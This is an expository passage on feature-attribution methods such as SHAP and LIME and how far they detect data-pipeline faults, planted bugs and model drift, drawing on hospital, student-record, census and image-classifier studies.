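$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

Suppose $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$. If the output reaches 0.01 at some point, it stays above zero for a distance of 0.01 on either side, because it cannot change faster than the feature does. This 0.02-wide stretch covers 40% of the neighbourhood. The probability that five random points all miss it is $0.6^5 \approx 0.08$, so the sensitivity is about 92%.

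The formula doesn't account for peaks near the edges of the neighbourhood. If the peak lies at the very end, only half of the stretch fits inside, so each point has a 20% chance of landing in it, and five points detect it only 67% of the time. Sensitivity here means the worst case, so it is 67%. Evenly spaced points do better. If the user divides the neighbourhood into thirds and runs the model at the middle of each, no peak is more than 0.0084 from a tested point, so three runs detect every sensitive model.

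The paper gives two versions of the rejection rule. In the main text, an output must exceed $\varepsilon$ to count, while in Appendix D it only has to exceed zero. Only the appendix version fits the formula, because the sensitive set includes models whose output peaks at exactly $\varepsilon$. The rule in the main text would miss such a model no matter how many times the user ran it.

A real network's output will rarely change by exactly zero, so the user needs a tolerance. If changes of up to 0.005 count as harmless, being certain of the result takes six evenly spaced runs instead of three. The user also needs a trustworthy upper limit $L$ on the slope, because a steeper model could have a narrow peak between the tested points.

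The number of runs needed grows quickly when several features can change together. For ten features, such as the pixels of a small watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues give roughly 20,000 runs for a sensitivity above 90%, though their formula gives 88% for that many runs. If the peak lies in a corner of the neighbourhood, where all ten features are at their limits, the true sensitivity is only about 0.2%. An even grid of $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ points would catch every case. A lower bound in the appendix implies that no method of this kind could reach 90% sensitivity without false alarms in fewer than about 900 runs, even if each run also returned the gradient. Testing the ten pixels one at a time takes only 30 runs, but it would miss a model that reacts only to the watermark as a whole.

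An analyst who already suspects a particular feature or a small group of features can get a direct answer from repeated runs with little computation. Without a suspected feature or group, attribution scores may still help the analyst decide what to test first.

### Whether the answer could improve the decision

In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman, Ziyang Guo and Berk Ustun argue that researchers should judge explanations by how much they improve decisions. To do this, a researcher would have to specify the possible actions, the unknown fact on which their success depends, the information available and a rule that scores each outcome. They propose three measures. The first is how much an ideally rational person who knew only the overall odds would gain from seeing the features of each case. The second is how much that person would gain from the features if already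 given the human users' predictions. The third is how much the explanation improves decisions in a randomised experiment in which only some users receive it.

The ideal-person measure can show, before a study starts, that explanations could add too little to justify running it. Suppose a lender earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 5 on a default, and 5% of applicants default. Approving everybody earns $0.95 - 0.25 = 0.70$ per applicant, and perfect foresight would earn 0.95. Explanations of individual cases can therefore add at most 0.25 per applicant, and they would add less in practice because real features don't predict defaults perfectly.

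On this account, attribution scores add no information about a case beyond what its features already contain. If the unknown is a fact about the case, such as whether the applicant will repay, the scores therefore can't help an ideally rational decision-maker. They can only help imperfect people use the features better. An auditor wants to learn about the model, and scores can provide new information about that, within the limits set by the theorem.

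A reader of Hullman's post objected that a loan officer might rightly overrule a model after learning that it had marked down a transgender applicant for low job security, even if doing so made the decisions score worse. Hullman agreed that explanations can also have value when the scoring rule itself is wrong. Scoring decisions against a fixed rule would miss that benefit.

### What a study should report

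Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for studies that use local scores:

- The model, and the exact output that the scores explain.
- What counts as a feature (pixels or patches, for instance), and any processing of the scores before display.
- The baseline.
- The value function or the perturbation distribution.
- The path, or the method for sampling sets of features.
- The axioms that the method satisfies and those it does not.
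- The number of samples, the random seeds and the remaining uncertainty.
- A sanity check, such as whether the scores change when random numbers replace the model's weights.
- One measure of how well the scores match the model's behaviour and one of how stable they are.
- The known weaknesses that apply in this setting.

With these items, another researcher could reproduce the scores and see which of the choices in the previous section produced them. The checklist is meant to help readers judge whether the scores suit the user's question, but researchers can complete all ten items without stating that question. They could report every item for the loan applicant's score of 0.3, and the applicant might still not know whether a higher income would help. Adding two entries to the checklist would expose this problem: the change that the user wants to compare (an income of 60,000 instead of 50,000)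 and the decision that depends on it (whether to wait for a pay rise before applying again).

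## Data-pipeline errors in a hospital system and in student records

A data pipeline is the chain of programs that collects records, cleans them and turns them into features for a model. A fault in the chain usually feeds the model wrong numbers without crashing anything. The predictions get worse, which can look like chance. The two cases below are a model of operating times in two large hospitals and a model of students' answers on a tutoring platform. Together they contain four such faults and one real change in medical practice. Attribution scores shifted in all five, but the scores alone never showed what kind of problem had caused the shift.

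### Attributing the loss instead of the prediction

An ordinary SHAP score tells an engineer how far a feature moved a prediction, but not whether it moved the prediction towards the truth. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, addressed the second question for models built from decision trees. Their software, TreeExplainer, computes Shapley values for such models quickly enough to score every case in a large dataset, and it can score a model's loss as well as its output. The value function becomes

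$$v(S) = E\bigl[\ell\bigl(f(x_S, X_{\bar S}),\, y\bigr)\bigr]$$

where $y$ is the true outcome of the case and the unknown features come from the whole population, as in marginal SHAP. A negative score means that the feature reduced the error in this case, and a positive score means that it increased the error. Shapley values of a prediction don't convert exactly into Shapley values of its loss, so Lundberg and colleagues used an approximation that compares each case with 200 background cases, one at a time.

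Loss attribution gives each feature a score for every case, whereas SAGE gives it one score for the whole dataset. An engineer can therefore plot loss-attribution scores over time, in what Lundberg and colleagues call a monitoring plot.

The method works only once the outcome is known. A hospital learns the length of an operation the same day, but a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, lists outcomes that arrive late, never arrive, or disappear because somebody acted on the prediction. For example, a bank that refuses a risky applicant never finds out whether that applicant would have repaid.

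### Operating rooms 6 and 13

The hospital data covered 147,000 procedures over four years. Lundberg and colleagues trained a model on the first year to predict how long each patient would spend in the operating room, using 2,185 features such as diagnosis codes, the type of procedure and the room. They then ran the model on the next three years as if the hospitals were using it. Two-thirds of the way through the dataset, they swapped the labels of rooms 6 and 13 to imitate the kind of coding change programmers often make while developing a pipeline.

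The overall squared error, averaged over the nearest 1,000 procedures, did not reveal the swap. In the monitoring plot for the room-6 feature, the values changed from negative to positive at the swap, meaning that a feature that had been reducing the error began to increase it. Lundberg and colleagues explain that the two rooms host only a small fraction of all procedures, so the extra error is too small to see in the average.

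A small example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose operations in room 6 take three hours on average and operations everywhere else take two, with a standard deviation of one hour. The model uses only the room, so it returns 3 for room 6 and 2 for any other. Rooms 6 and 13 each host 2% of operations. If an operation recorded in room 6 lasts $y$ hours, the loss attribution of the room is approximately

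$$(3-y)^2 - (2-y)^2 = 5 - 2y$$

Before the swap these operations last three hours on average, and the average score is −1. After the swap they actually take place in room 13 and last two hours, so the average score is +1.

| Quantity, over 1,000 operations | Before the swap | After the swap | Typical chance variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average squared error, all rooms | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.045 |
| Average loss attribution, the 20 operations recorded in room 6 | −1 | +1 | 0.45 |

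The overall error rises by less than its usual chance variation, while the room-6 score moves by more than four times its own.

In this example, a simpler check would detect the swap equally well: a monthly table of average operation lengths by room. The score $5 - 2y$ depends only on how long the operation lasted, so the monitoring plot is just the average length of operations recorded in room 6 on a different scale. In the real hospitals, the mix of operations in a room could also change, so it would be better to compare the average difference between actual and predicted length in each room. Lundberg and colleagues compared their plots with the overall loss and with feature statistics, but not with errors broken down by room. Loss attribution has the advantage over such a breakdown that one calculation covers all 2,185 features, including numerical ones that have no natural groups.

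Lundberg and colleagues also knew which feature and time period to check. If a hospital monitored all 2,185 features using a rule with a 1% chance of a false alarm per feature, it would get about 22 false alarms at every check. The paper shows that the plot can make a known fault visible, but not that staff would have found an unknown one among 2,185 plots.

### A blank field and a faster heart procedure

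Two other plots partly offset that weakness because they revealed problems that nobody had planted. The data had already been cleaned, but the researchers had missed both problems.

The loss attribution of the general-anaesthesia feature spiked shortly after the simulated deployment began. The affected procedures all came from one hospital, where the field for the type of anaesthesia was blank. Lundberg and colleagues checked the hospital's system and found that a configuration fault had temporarily broken the link between this field and the note that records the start of general anaesthesia. Completing the note should have filled in the field automatically. A weekly count of blank fields at each hospital would have found the problem without a model or outcome data.

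The other plot concerned a feature that marks patients undergoing ablation for atrial fibrillation, which treats an irregular heartbeat by scarring heart tissue. The feature reduced the loss during training and for some time afterwards, but it gradually became less useful and was increasing the loss by the end. Lundberg and colleagues compared its scores early and late in the deployment period and found a p-value of $5.4 \times 10^{-19}$. Even multiplied by 2,185 to allow for the number of features they could have picked, the p-value is far too small for chance to be a plausible explanation.

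The records were correct this time. The hospital had begun to use a catheter that freezes the heart tissue, which takes less time than burning it point by point. The burning catheters had improved too, with sensors that show how firmly the tip touches the heart wall, and specialised technicians had shortened the preparation. Data from the hospital's laboratory confirmed that the average length of the procedure fell sharply during 2014.

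These problems need different repairs. The hospital should restore the link between the anaesthesia fields and fill in the missing values, but it should retrain the heart-procedure model on recent cases, because those records are already correct. Each plot shows only that a feature has started to hurt the predictions. Loss attribution therefore identifies which features account for the error, but gives only suggestive evidence about whether the pipeline is broken.

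### Duplicated answers in student records

In the hospital, the faults appeared after training and made the predictions worse. A fault present in both the training and the test data can make a model look better than it is, and monitoring over time will not reveal it. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (Padi, Morampudi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a fault in ASSISTments 2009, a public dataset from an online tutoring platform.

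Knowledge tracing uses a student's earlier work to predict whether the student will answer a question correctly. Padi and colleagues trained an ensemble of decision trees on 13 features, including recent accuracy, the share of correct answers among the student's last ten. The version of the dataset they first used stores a question once for each skill it tests, so a question on both fractions and percentages takes up two adjacent rows with the same answer. When the program computes recent accuracy for the second row, it counts the first row as part of the student's past. The feature then already includes the answer the model should predict.

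Of 459,208 rows with a skill label, 283,105 were distinct interactions and 176,103 were repeated copies. Padi and colleagues used the AUC to measure how well recent accuracy alone separated correct answers from incorrect ones. The AUC is the probability that recent accuracy is higher for a randomly chosen correct answer than for a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC was 0.965 on the copies and 0.674 on the first row of each interaction.

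The AUC of 0.965 is higher than the explanation would suggest. One copy among ten answers changes the average by only 0.1. If recent accuracy has a standard deviation of about 0.2 among correct answers and among incorrect ones, that shift would raise the AUC from 0.674 to roughly 0.8. Questions with many skills put more copies into the window, which may account for the rest, but Padi and colleagues don't break the figure down. The repair removed the whole effect, since recent accuracy has an AUC of 0.677 on the rebuilt data.

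The repair lowered the mean absolute SHAP score of recent accuracy from 1.384, the highest of the 13 features, to 0.213, the fifth highest. The scores are in log-odds, so recent accuracy typically raised or lowered the predicted odds of a correct answer by a factor of about 4 before the repair and about 1.2 after it. Padi and colleagues also removed 26,047 rows of tutoring sub-questions during the repair, so the duplicates may not account for the entire fall.

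An earlier version of the paper reported that recency and spacing dominated the predictions on ASSISTments 2009 but not on a larger dataset from 2012. On the rebuilt data, question difficulty ranks first in both datasets. Padi and colleagues withdrew the claimed difference, along with any advice about spacing out students' revision and the argument, based on that difference, that every deployment needs its own study of feature importance. They had also grouped recent accuracy with the recency and spacing features, although it measures how well a student has done lately, not how practice is distributed over time. Removing that group lowered AUC by 0.080 before the corrections and by 0.005 after them, and moving recent accuracy to another group may explain part of the change.

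They also withdrew their claim that their model beat neural networks by 7.7 to 9.7 points, for a mostly separate reason. Their model had received information that the networks lacked. When they limited it to the information the networks received, it scored 0.717 on the rebuilt 2009 data, against 0.720 for the best-known of the networks.

SHAP correctly showed that the contaminated model depended heavily on recent accuracy. This dependence was a property of the file, and it was a mistake to interpret it as a finding about learning.

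### A leak in the encoding of difficulty

Padi and colleagues found a second fault in how they measured difficulty. Target encoding replaces a label such as "fractions" with the average outcome for that label, here the share of students who answered correctly. If the average includes a row's own answer, the feature leaks that answer. They first tried to prevent this by leaving each row's own answer out of its average, which made the leak worse.

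Suppose 70 of 101 training answers on fractions are correct. The average of the other 100 answers is 0.69 for a row with a correct answer and 0.70 for a row with an incorrect one. A decision tree can split the rows between these two values and predict every training answer on fractions correctly. For new students, the average comes from all 101 training answers and is 0.693 for everyone, so the split can't help predict their answers.

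Padi and colleagues report that the AUC on held-out students fell from about 0.77 to about 0.63, and that skill difficulty's share of all attribution rose to 36%. They repaired the leak by splitting the training rows into five groups and computing each row's average from the other four groups.

The encoding leak lowered test accuracy, whereas the duplicates raised it because they were in the test data too. The leak existed only in the training data, so an engineer who compared training and test accuracy would have seen a large gap. Computing the AUC of each feature separately would probably not have found the leak, because the ranking of the rows across more than a hundred skills depends mostly on how hard each skill is, and a difference of 0.01 within a skill hardly affects it.

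### Which check exposed which fault

Padi and colleagues give two accounts of how they discovered the duplicates. In their description of the data, they credit the one-feature screen, which computes the AUC of each feature alone. In their discussion, they say that both faults were exposed by "removal-based diagnostics", which are tests that drop the highest-ranked features and retrain the model.

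The removal test on the contaminated data did produce a warning sign. The AUC was 0.805 with one feature removed, 0.817 with two and 0.816 with three, although a model should not improve as it loses its most useful information. The earlier version of the paper mistakenly omitted the result for two features, which made the rise look smaller. On the rebuilt data, the AUC falls at every step, from 0.763 to 0.757 to 0.739, and Padi and colleagues attribute the rise on the contaminated data to the leak.

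A rise of this kind shows that there is a fault but doesn't identify it. The screen identified the feature and the type of fault, so the more specific account, which credits the screen, seems better. But comparing 0.965 with 0.674 also requires knowing which rows are copies. Counting repeated order numbers, which all copies of an interaction share, would have been enough to find them. Other researchers had already documented the duplicates and shown that removing them lowered a neural network's AUC from about 0.86 to between 0.73 and 0.75.

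The two accounts agree about the encoding leak. The removal test failed before the repair and passed afterwards. The test used SHAP's ranking, but other rankings might have worked just as well. On the repaired data, permutation importance and a score built into the tree software performed about as well as SHAP in the same test.

Padi and colleagues also found that the SHAP ranking on the rebuilt data stayed almost exactly the same across different samples of students. A stability check like this can't detect this type of leak, because the duplicates affect every sample in the same way.

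### Monitoring attributions without outcomes

Companies that monitor deployed models often can't wait for outcomes, so they track attributions of the prediction instead of the loss. Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift* and AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* describe commercial services that warn customers when attributions move away from their values in a reference period. AWS now says it plans no new features for the product that includes its service.

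These services would probably miss the swapped operating rooms. In the invented example above, the room feature adds one hour to the prediction for an operation recorded in room 6, both before and after the swap. The prediction stays the same even though the correct answer has changed. If the two rooms are equally busy, the attributions look the same throughout.

Feature-attribution methods can detect a feature that stops arriving. *Monitoring feature attributions* (Taly and Sato, 2021) describes an alert in October 2019 on a Google model that recommended content to billions of users. The attribution of one feature had dropped suddenly, along with the model's accuracy. Another team produced the feature, and an infrastructure migration had left it without a value in many cases. After an engineer retrained the model, it relied on two other features instead, and its accuracy recovered. A count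 of missing values would have shown the same fault, but the attribution also measured how much the predictions had relied on the feature, which gave a reason to treat the fault as urgent.

Taly and Sato also construct a case in which monitoring attributions fails. The correct answer is 1 if exactly one of two yes/no features is 1, but the model always returns the first feature. The second feature is always 0 in training, which makes the model always right, but changes to always 1 in service, which makes the model always wrong. The attributions stay the same because the model ignores the second feature, whereas an ordinary statistic on that feature would reveal the change immediately. Taly and Sato recommend monitoring both attributions and feature statistics.

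Meta uses attributions later, after outcomes have shown that something is wrong. *Root Causing Prediction Anomalies Using Explainable AI* (Vishnampet, Shenoy and colleagues, 2024) describes advertising models that have thousands of features and keep learning from users' clicks. One corrupted feature can change which advertisements people see, and the resulting clicks then distort the next round of training. When the number of predicted clicks differs from the actual number, the system replaces each feature with a fixed default value, measures the change in the prediction, and compares the results with those from the same hour the day before. Engineers receive a list of the 30 features whose importance has changed most.

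Vishnampet and colleagues tested this on 11 corruptions, ten of them simulated and one based on a real incident. The lists contained 15 of the 22 corrupted features, or 68%. On the ten cases that both methods covered, the attribution ranking found 13 of 20 corrupted features, or 65%, while ranking features by the change in their correlation with the prediction found 35%. Each list contained one or two corrupted features, so at least 28 of the 30 features that an engineer had to examine were sound, though 30 is still few compared with thousands. The attribution ranking takes about 20 million runs of the model for 1,000 features, whereas the correlations need no extra runs.

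Meta also tried to raise alarms directly from shifts in attribution, but the alarms had low precision because the engineers found it hard to distinguish corrupted features from changes in users' behaviour. Experts still examine the list and decide on the cause.

A hospital study shows the same ambiguity. In *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift and detect emergent health risks* (2021), Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues trained a model to predict which patients in a Southampton emergency department would need admission, then checked how it would have performed when COVID-19 arrived. Its AUC fell from 0.856 to 0.826. In the first weeks of March 2020 the fall was still within the margin of error, but the attribution of patients' breathing rate had already risen.

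The rise could mean that more patients were struggling to breathe, or that staff were recording breathing rates more often. Duckworth and colleagues propose the score as an early sign of respiratory disease, but also say it probably reflects changes in procedure or record-keeping. In their plain statistics, the share of patients with recorded vital signs rose at about that time. Comparing only patients whose breathing rate was recorded would help separate the two explanations.

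Recent studies differ on how far to rely on these scores. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), a doctoral thesis, argues that tests on a model's inputs or outputs have limited ability to identify changes in its behaviour, and studies the distribution of attributions as an alternative. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, report that SHAP rankings can stay the same while a model fails. They added random noise to several datasets, including records of criminal defendants and credit applicants, and ran tree models on the noisy data without retraining. False positives rose sharply for some protected groups, while the feature rankings remained stable.

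Part of that stability may come from how Zafar and colleagues measured it. They compared which features ranked highest and in what order. If every score fell by half, both measures would still show perfect agreement, but the average size of the scores, which Taly and Sato recommend tracking, would also fall by half. The experiment is good evidence against monitoring the ranking alone. Their proposed system calls for an audit if any one of several checks fails, including a drift test and an estimate of accuracy from the model's own confidence. This catches more faults, but each check also adds its own false alarms.

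### Schema checks, drift statistics and one-feature screens

Three simpler checks are alternatives to attribution. A schema check tests whether the records obey fixed rules, for example that a field is never blank or an identifier never repeats. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) also describes rules between columns, such as a rule that one column must determine another. A drift statistic compares the distribution of a feature in two periods. An engineer can also repeat the one-feature screen from the student data every month.

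The table compares these checks on the five problems. "Detected" marks a result that the researchers reported. The other entries follow from how each problem arises, and nobody has tested them on these data.

| Problem | Schema check | Drift statistic | One-feature screen | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped operating rooms | Would miss it, since both labels are valid | Would miss it if the rooms are equally busy | Should detect it if repeated over time | Detected, using the loss |
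| Blank anaesthesia field | Should detect it | Should detect it | Might detect it | Detected, using the loss |
| Faster heart procedure | Would miss it | Would miss it if the number of patients stays the same | Should detect it if repeated over time | Detected, using the loss |
| Duplicated answers | Should detect it | Would miss it, since copies are in all the data | Detected | Ranked the leaking feature first, but the researchers misread the result |
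| Leak in the encoding of difficulty | Would miss it | Would probably miss it | Would probably miss it | Gave the leaking feature 36% of all attribution; a removal test exposed the leak |

Lundberg and colleagues use the example of equally busy rooms to argue against relying on feature statistics. A drift test on pairs of features might still detect the swap. If surgeons use room 6 mainly for one kind of operation, the swap immediately changes how often that operation is recorded with each room, even though the count for each room stays the same.

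Schema checks and drift statistics take little compute and don't require outcome data, so it makes sense to run them first. But *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* points out that valid data don't guarantee a stable model, and that drift doesn't prove a loss of performance. Attribution helps assess whether drift has affected performance. If 50 features have drifted, attribution scores indicate which of them the predictions depend on, and loss attribution measures how much the drift has increased the model's error.

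None of the four checks identifies the cause. To find it, the researchers had to inspect the hospital's record system and ask what had changed in the heart laboratory. For the student data, they had to look at how the file stored its rows and how their own program computed an average.

One of the 13 student features, the time the student took to answer the current question, shows why this last step is necessary. The tutoring system can't know this time until the student has answered, so the feature can't be used to predict the answer in advance. Nothing in the feature's results looks suspicious. Its values are accurate, it predicts the outcome only moderately well alone, with an AUC of at most 0.620, and its SHAP score ranks third on the rebuilt 2009 data. Padi and colleagues identified the problem by asking when each value becomes available. They also report results without the feature,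 which lowers the AUC from 0.786 to 0.775 when removed.

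## Whether attributions reveal deliberately planted faults

Researchers who find a fault in a working pipeline, as in the hospital and student records, can't tell how many others they missed. If they plant the fault themselves, they know the right answer for every model and can count false alarms on models without the fault. Two controlled studies did this, one with image classifiers in 2020 and one with census records in 2022. The models in both are old, but the researchers tested SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients, which are still widely used.

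### Bugs in the data, the model and the input

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, sorted bugs by the point at which they enter:

- Data contamination is a defect in the training examples, in their features or their labels.
- Model contamination is a defect in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Faulty code might reset some of them to random values, for instance.
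- Test-time contamination is a defect in the inputs that the finished model receives, such as pictures of a kind that never appeared in training.

The researchers planted four bugs: a spurious background and wrong labels in the data, re-initialised weights in the model, and unfamiliar pictures at test time. They tested about 15 attribution methods, including the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, LIME, Kernel SHAP and versions of layer-wise relevance propagation. For an image, each method produces a map in which bright pixels have high scores. They compared maps using the rank correlation between the pixels' scores and an index of visual similarity, which is 1 for identical maps.

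To test whether attributions reveal a spurious background, Adebayo and colleagues pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. When shown only a background, the network predicted the class paired with it 97% of the time, so it had learned the shortcut. The ideal map would put all the relevance on the background and none on the animal. Most methods' maps had a similarity of 0.44 to 0.70 to this ideal, though two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.1. A second target weighted the ideal map by the method's own map of the background alone. Similarity to this target ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, and Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the methods identify the spurious background.

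That conclusion is probably right for many of the methods, but the scores are weaker evidence for it than they appear. The second target comes partly from the method under test, so a method can score well just by treating the same background pixels the same way twice. The researchers compared the scores with those of random noise, which were close to zero, but not with scores from a sound network on the same pictures. A method that highlights sharp edges in any picture would highlight bamboo stems whatever the network had learned.

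The label-bug test swapped the labels of 10% of the training pictures. It then compared a picture's attribution map from a network trained with the correct label to its map from a network trained with the wrong one. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method. If the map looks the same either way, it can't be used to tell mislabelled pictures from correctly labelled ones.

One likely reason is that a map shows where the evidence lies but not which answer it supports. The gradient map in this study drops the sign of each slope. A network that has memorised a particular bird as a dog may still depend on the bird's pixels, and its map would then look normal.

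Influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected a prediction, did better in a small trial. The researchers ranked training pictures by how much each one influenced the model's prediction for that same picture. To reach a given mislabeled picture, they had to check 11% of the training set on average, across 50 examples. A random order would require about 50%, and a perfect ranking about 5%, since a tenth of the labels were wrong. Adebayo and colleagues call this result promising but preliminary.

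### Re-initialised weights and unfamiliar pictures

To plant the model bug, the researchers took a network trained on a large collection of photographs and replaced its weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output. The maps from one group of methods, including guided backpropagation, DeconvNet, PatternNet and a version of relevance propagation, hardly changed while only the layers nearest the output were random. These methods, which alter the usual backward pass and add up mainly positive contributions, are therefore no use for detecting this bug. Yet guided backpropagation scored 0.82 against the second target in the background test, which is another reason to doubt that a high score there reflects what the network learned.

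The other methods' maps did change, but an engineer would need the original map to notice. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that the bug also visibly lowers accuracy, so a small set of labelled pictures would reveal it without any map.

For the test-time bug, networks trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, or on photographs were given pictures of clothing. Their gradient maps had similarities of 0.70, 0.70 and 0.57 to those from a network trained on clothing, so a person looking at one might not suspect anything. However, the rank correlation of the pixels was close to zero for most methods.

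A difference in pixel rankings isn't reliable evidence of a bug, because rankings also differ for harmless reasons, such as the choice of attribution method. Adebayo and colleagues don't report how closely the rankings of two networks both trained on clothing would agree, so nobody can tell how much of the disagreement comes from the bug.

### What the quality testers relied on

The 2020 study also tested 54 people from a university mailing list, more than 80% of whom had some experience with machine learning. Each played the role of a quality tester at a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw pictures of four breeds at a time, each with the predicted breed and a map made by the gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. They rated whether the model was ready for customers from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") and gave a reason.

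Participants rejected the models with wrong labels, a re-initialised top layer or unfamiliar breeds, and they mostly cited the wrong predictions rather than the maps as their reason. The label bug was much cruder than in the first experiment because the researchers randomised all the training labels instead of swapping 10%. The model could do no better than guess among ten breeds, so a tester who knows dogs could reject it without a map.

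The spurious background was the only fault that participants needed the maps to detect. The test pictures had the same breed-specific backgrounds as the training pictures, so the model could name the breeds correctly by relying on the backgrounds. Most participants said the map did not highlight the part of the picture they expected, yet some still recommended the model.

| Map shown | Average rating, sound model | Average rating, spurious background |
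|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

The average ratings are more mixed than Adebayo and colleagues' summary of the study, which says that people fail to identify defective models using attributions. With the gradient or SmoothGrad, participants rated the spurious model at least 1.5 points lower than the sound one. The spurious model's predictions looked fine, so the attribution maps probably caused most of the drop. With Integrated Gradients, participants rated the spurious model slightly higher than the sound one.

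The researchers also caution that people may rely more on maps when they don't know the field. These users may also not know which part of the picture should matter, a problem the next section discusses for medical images.

### Data scientists and the spike at age 38

Data scientists working with tables usually can't judge a prediction at a glance, as testers who know dogs can. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, trained on 1994 American census records. Five used SHAP plots, and the other six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per feature, so plotting the curves shows the whole model.

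The researchers had planted several faults. For 10% of the high earners, they replaced the age with 38, the average age in the data, as careless handling of missing values might. The model learned that people aged exactly 38 tend to earn a lot, and the age plot spiked sharply at 38. The data also recorded education twice, in words and as a number, which divides its importance between two features.

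Four of the 11 participants noticed the missing-values fault and three noticed the redundant features, even though the researchers counted any expression of confusion or suspicion as noticing. Participants still rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One described the spike accurately and then accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

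In a follow-up survey of 197 practitioners, some saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared at the top. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no more likely than the others to mention a suspicion about it and rated it about as ready for deployment.

This study had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether the plots helped the few who succeeded. It also can't show whether the others failed because the answer was missing from the plots or because they overlooked it.

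### A simulated user

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, addressed the first possibility with a program. (They are not the group that compared marginal and conditional SHAP.) They train a second model, which they call an agent, to answer the user's question from the same material that a human participant would see. For the planted faults, the procedure is as follows:

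1. Draw a random part of the census data.
2. With probability one half, plant the fault in it.
3. Train a new income model on the result.
4. Sample a number of people from the data. For each, record the features, the model's prediction and the explanation. Together these records form one exam question, and the right answer is "fault" or "no fault".
5. Repeat the first four steps to collect up to 1,000 questions, and train the agent on them.
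6. Test the agent on 250 new questions.

Each explanation method gets its own agent, and another agent receives only the features and predictions. Every question involves a newly trained model, so the agents can't succeed by memorising one model's quirks. High accuracy on new questions shows that the material an agent receives contains the answer in a form that a learner can extract.

The table gives the results for the missing-values fault. Guessing would be right half the time. The last column comes from a separate experiment on people.

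| Material | Agent, 1 person per question | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people | Human participants, 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 63% | 84% | 99.8% | 100% | 67% |
| Additive model | 65% | 88% | 100% | 100% | 64% |
| LIME | 55% | 57% | 65% | 76% | 48% |
| Predictions only | 58% | 57% | 58% | 67% | 41% |

A single explanation is almost useless for finding this fault, but 100 are enough. A high score for one 38-year-old could be genuine, and the spike is visible only when compared with the scores for people aged 37 and 39. LIME may do worse because it fits a simple rule over a wider neighbourhood, which would smooth out a spike one year wide.

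These figures seem to come from a stronger fault than the one Kaur and colleagues planted. The main text reports a fault affecting 10% of high earners, but an appendix explains that plots with 30% looked more like those in the earlier study. Other results in the paper also suggest that the table uses 30%. At 10%, with 1,000 people per question, the SHAP agent averaged 82% and the additive-model agent 75%, and both varied widely between repetitions.

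For redundant features, the fault-free version of the data had random values in one of the two columns. The researchers varied the share of records in which the columns matched. The accuracy of SHAP's agent rose from 75% when the columns matched in a tenth of the records to 99.7% when they matched in nine-tenths. The additive model's agent was erratic, averaging between 57% and 84%, and the other two agents stayed close to chance.

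An agent's accuracy is a lower limit on what the material reveals, because the answer may be present in a form that the agent didn't learn to use. The agent without explanations reached only 67%, although it had everybody's age and a count of ages would have exposed the 30% fault. Roughly a quarter of the people in these census records are high earners, so in a sample of 1,000 that fault adds about 70 people aged 38 to the 25 or so who would be there anyway. Similarly, a correlation between the two education columns would show that they match, without a model or an explanation.

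### People given the same explanations

Chen and colleagues then recruited 80 people through an online work platform, 20 for each kind of material, and gave them the missing-values task. Participants saw a plot for each feature that combined 1,000 explanations. They practised on 15 models with feedback and then judged 15 more without it.

The materials ranked in the same order for people as for the agents. People with SHAP or the additive model did significantly better than people with LIME or predictions only. But where the agents were always right, people were right about two-thirds of the time. SHAP's lead of about 27 percentage points over predictions alone also looks inflated, because people who saw only predictions scored 41%, clearly below guessing. SHAP's lead over guessing was about 17 points.

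Participants' scores with SHAP also varied widely around the average. If everyone had the same 67% chance of answering each question correctly, scores on 15 questions would have a standard deviation of about 12 points, but the actual figure was 27. Although the plots contained the answer for all participants, some probably learned to look for the spike and got nearly everything right, while others never noticed it.

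A second task shows that an explanation helps little when it doesn't contain the answer. Chen and colleagues asked whether raising one feature of a case would raise the model's output, like the loan applicant's question about income. They used artificial furniture prices that depended only on height and length. With LIME, the agent was right 99.7% of the time and people 69%. With SHAP, the agent was right 65% of the time, little better than its 60% without an explanation, and people 41%. This fits the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues. Better instructions wouldn't solve the problem. In a pilot, a fuller definition of the scores led many participants to assume that a positive score for length meant that a longer item would cost more.

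In a third task, predicting the model's own output, the agent reached perfect accuracy with LIME and 100 training examples. But the LIME display in the human study being reproduced included the prediction of LIME's simple model, which nearly gives away the answer. When the agent saw only the feature weights, its accuracy fell to 92%.

The agents are meant to screen explanations before a study on people, and Chen and colleagues warn against using the agents' accuracy to predict human accuracy. In *CoAX*, a newer study of how people use the scores, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) had 335 people predict a model's decisions and fitted a model of human memory and attention to their answers. When people saw importance scores without signs, a strategy that ignores the explanation best fitted 22% to 35% of test sessions, depending on the dataset. People who saw signed scores added up the bars.

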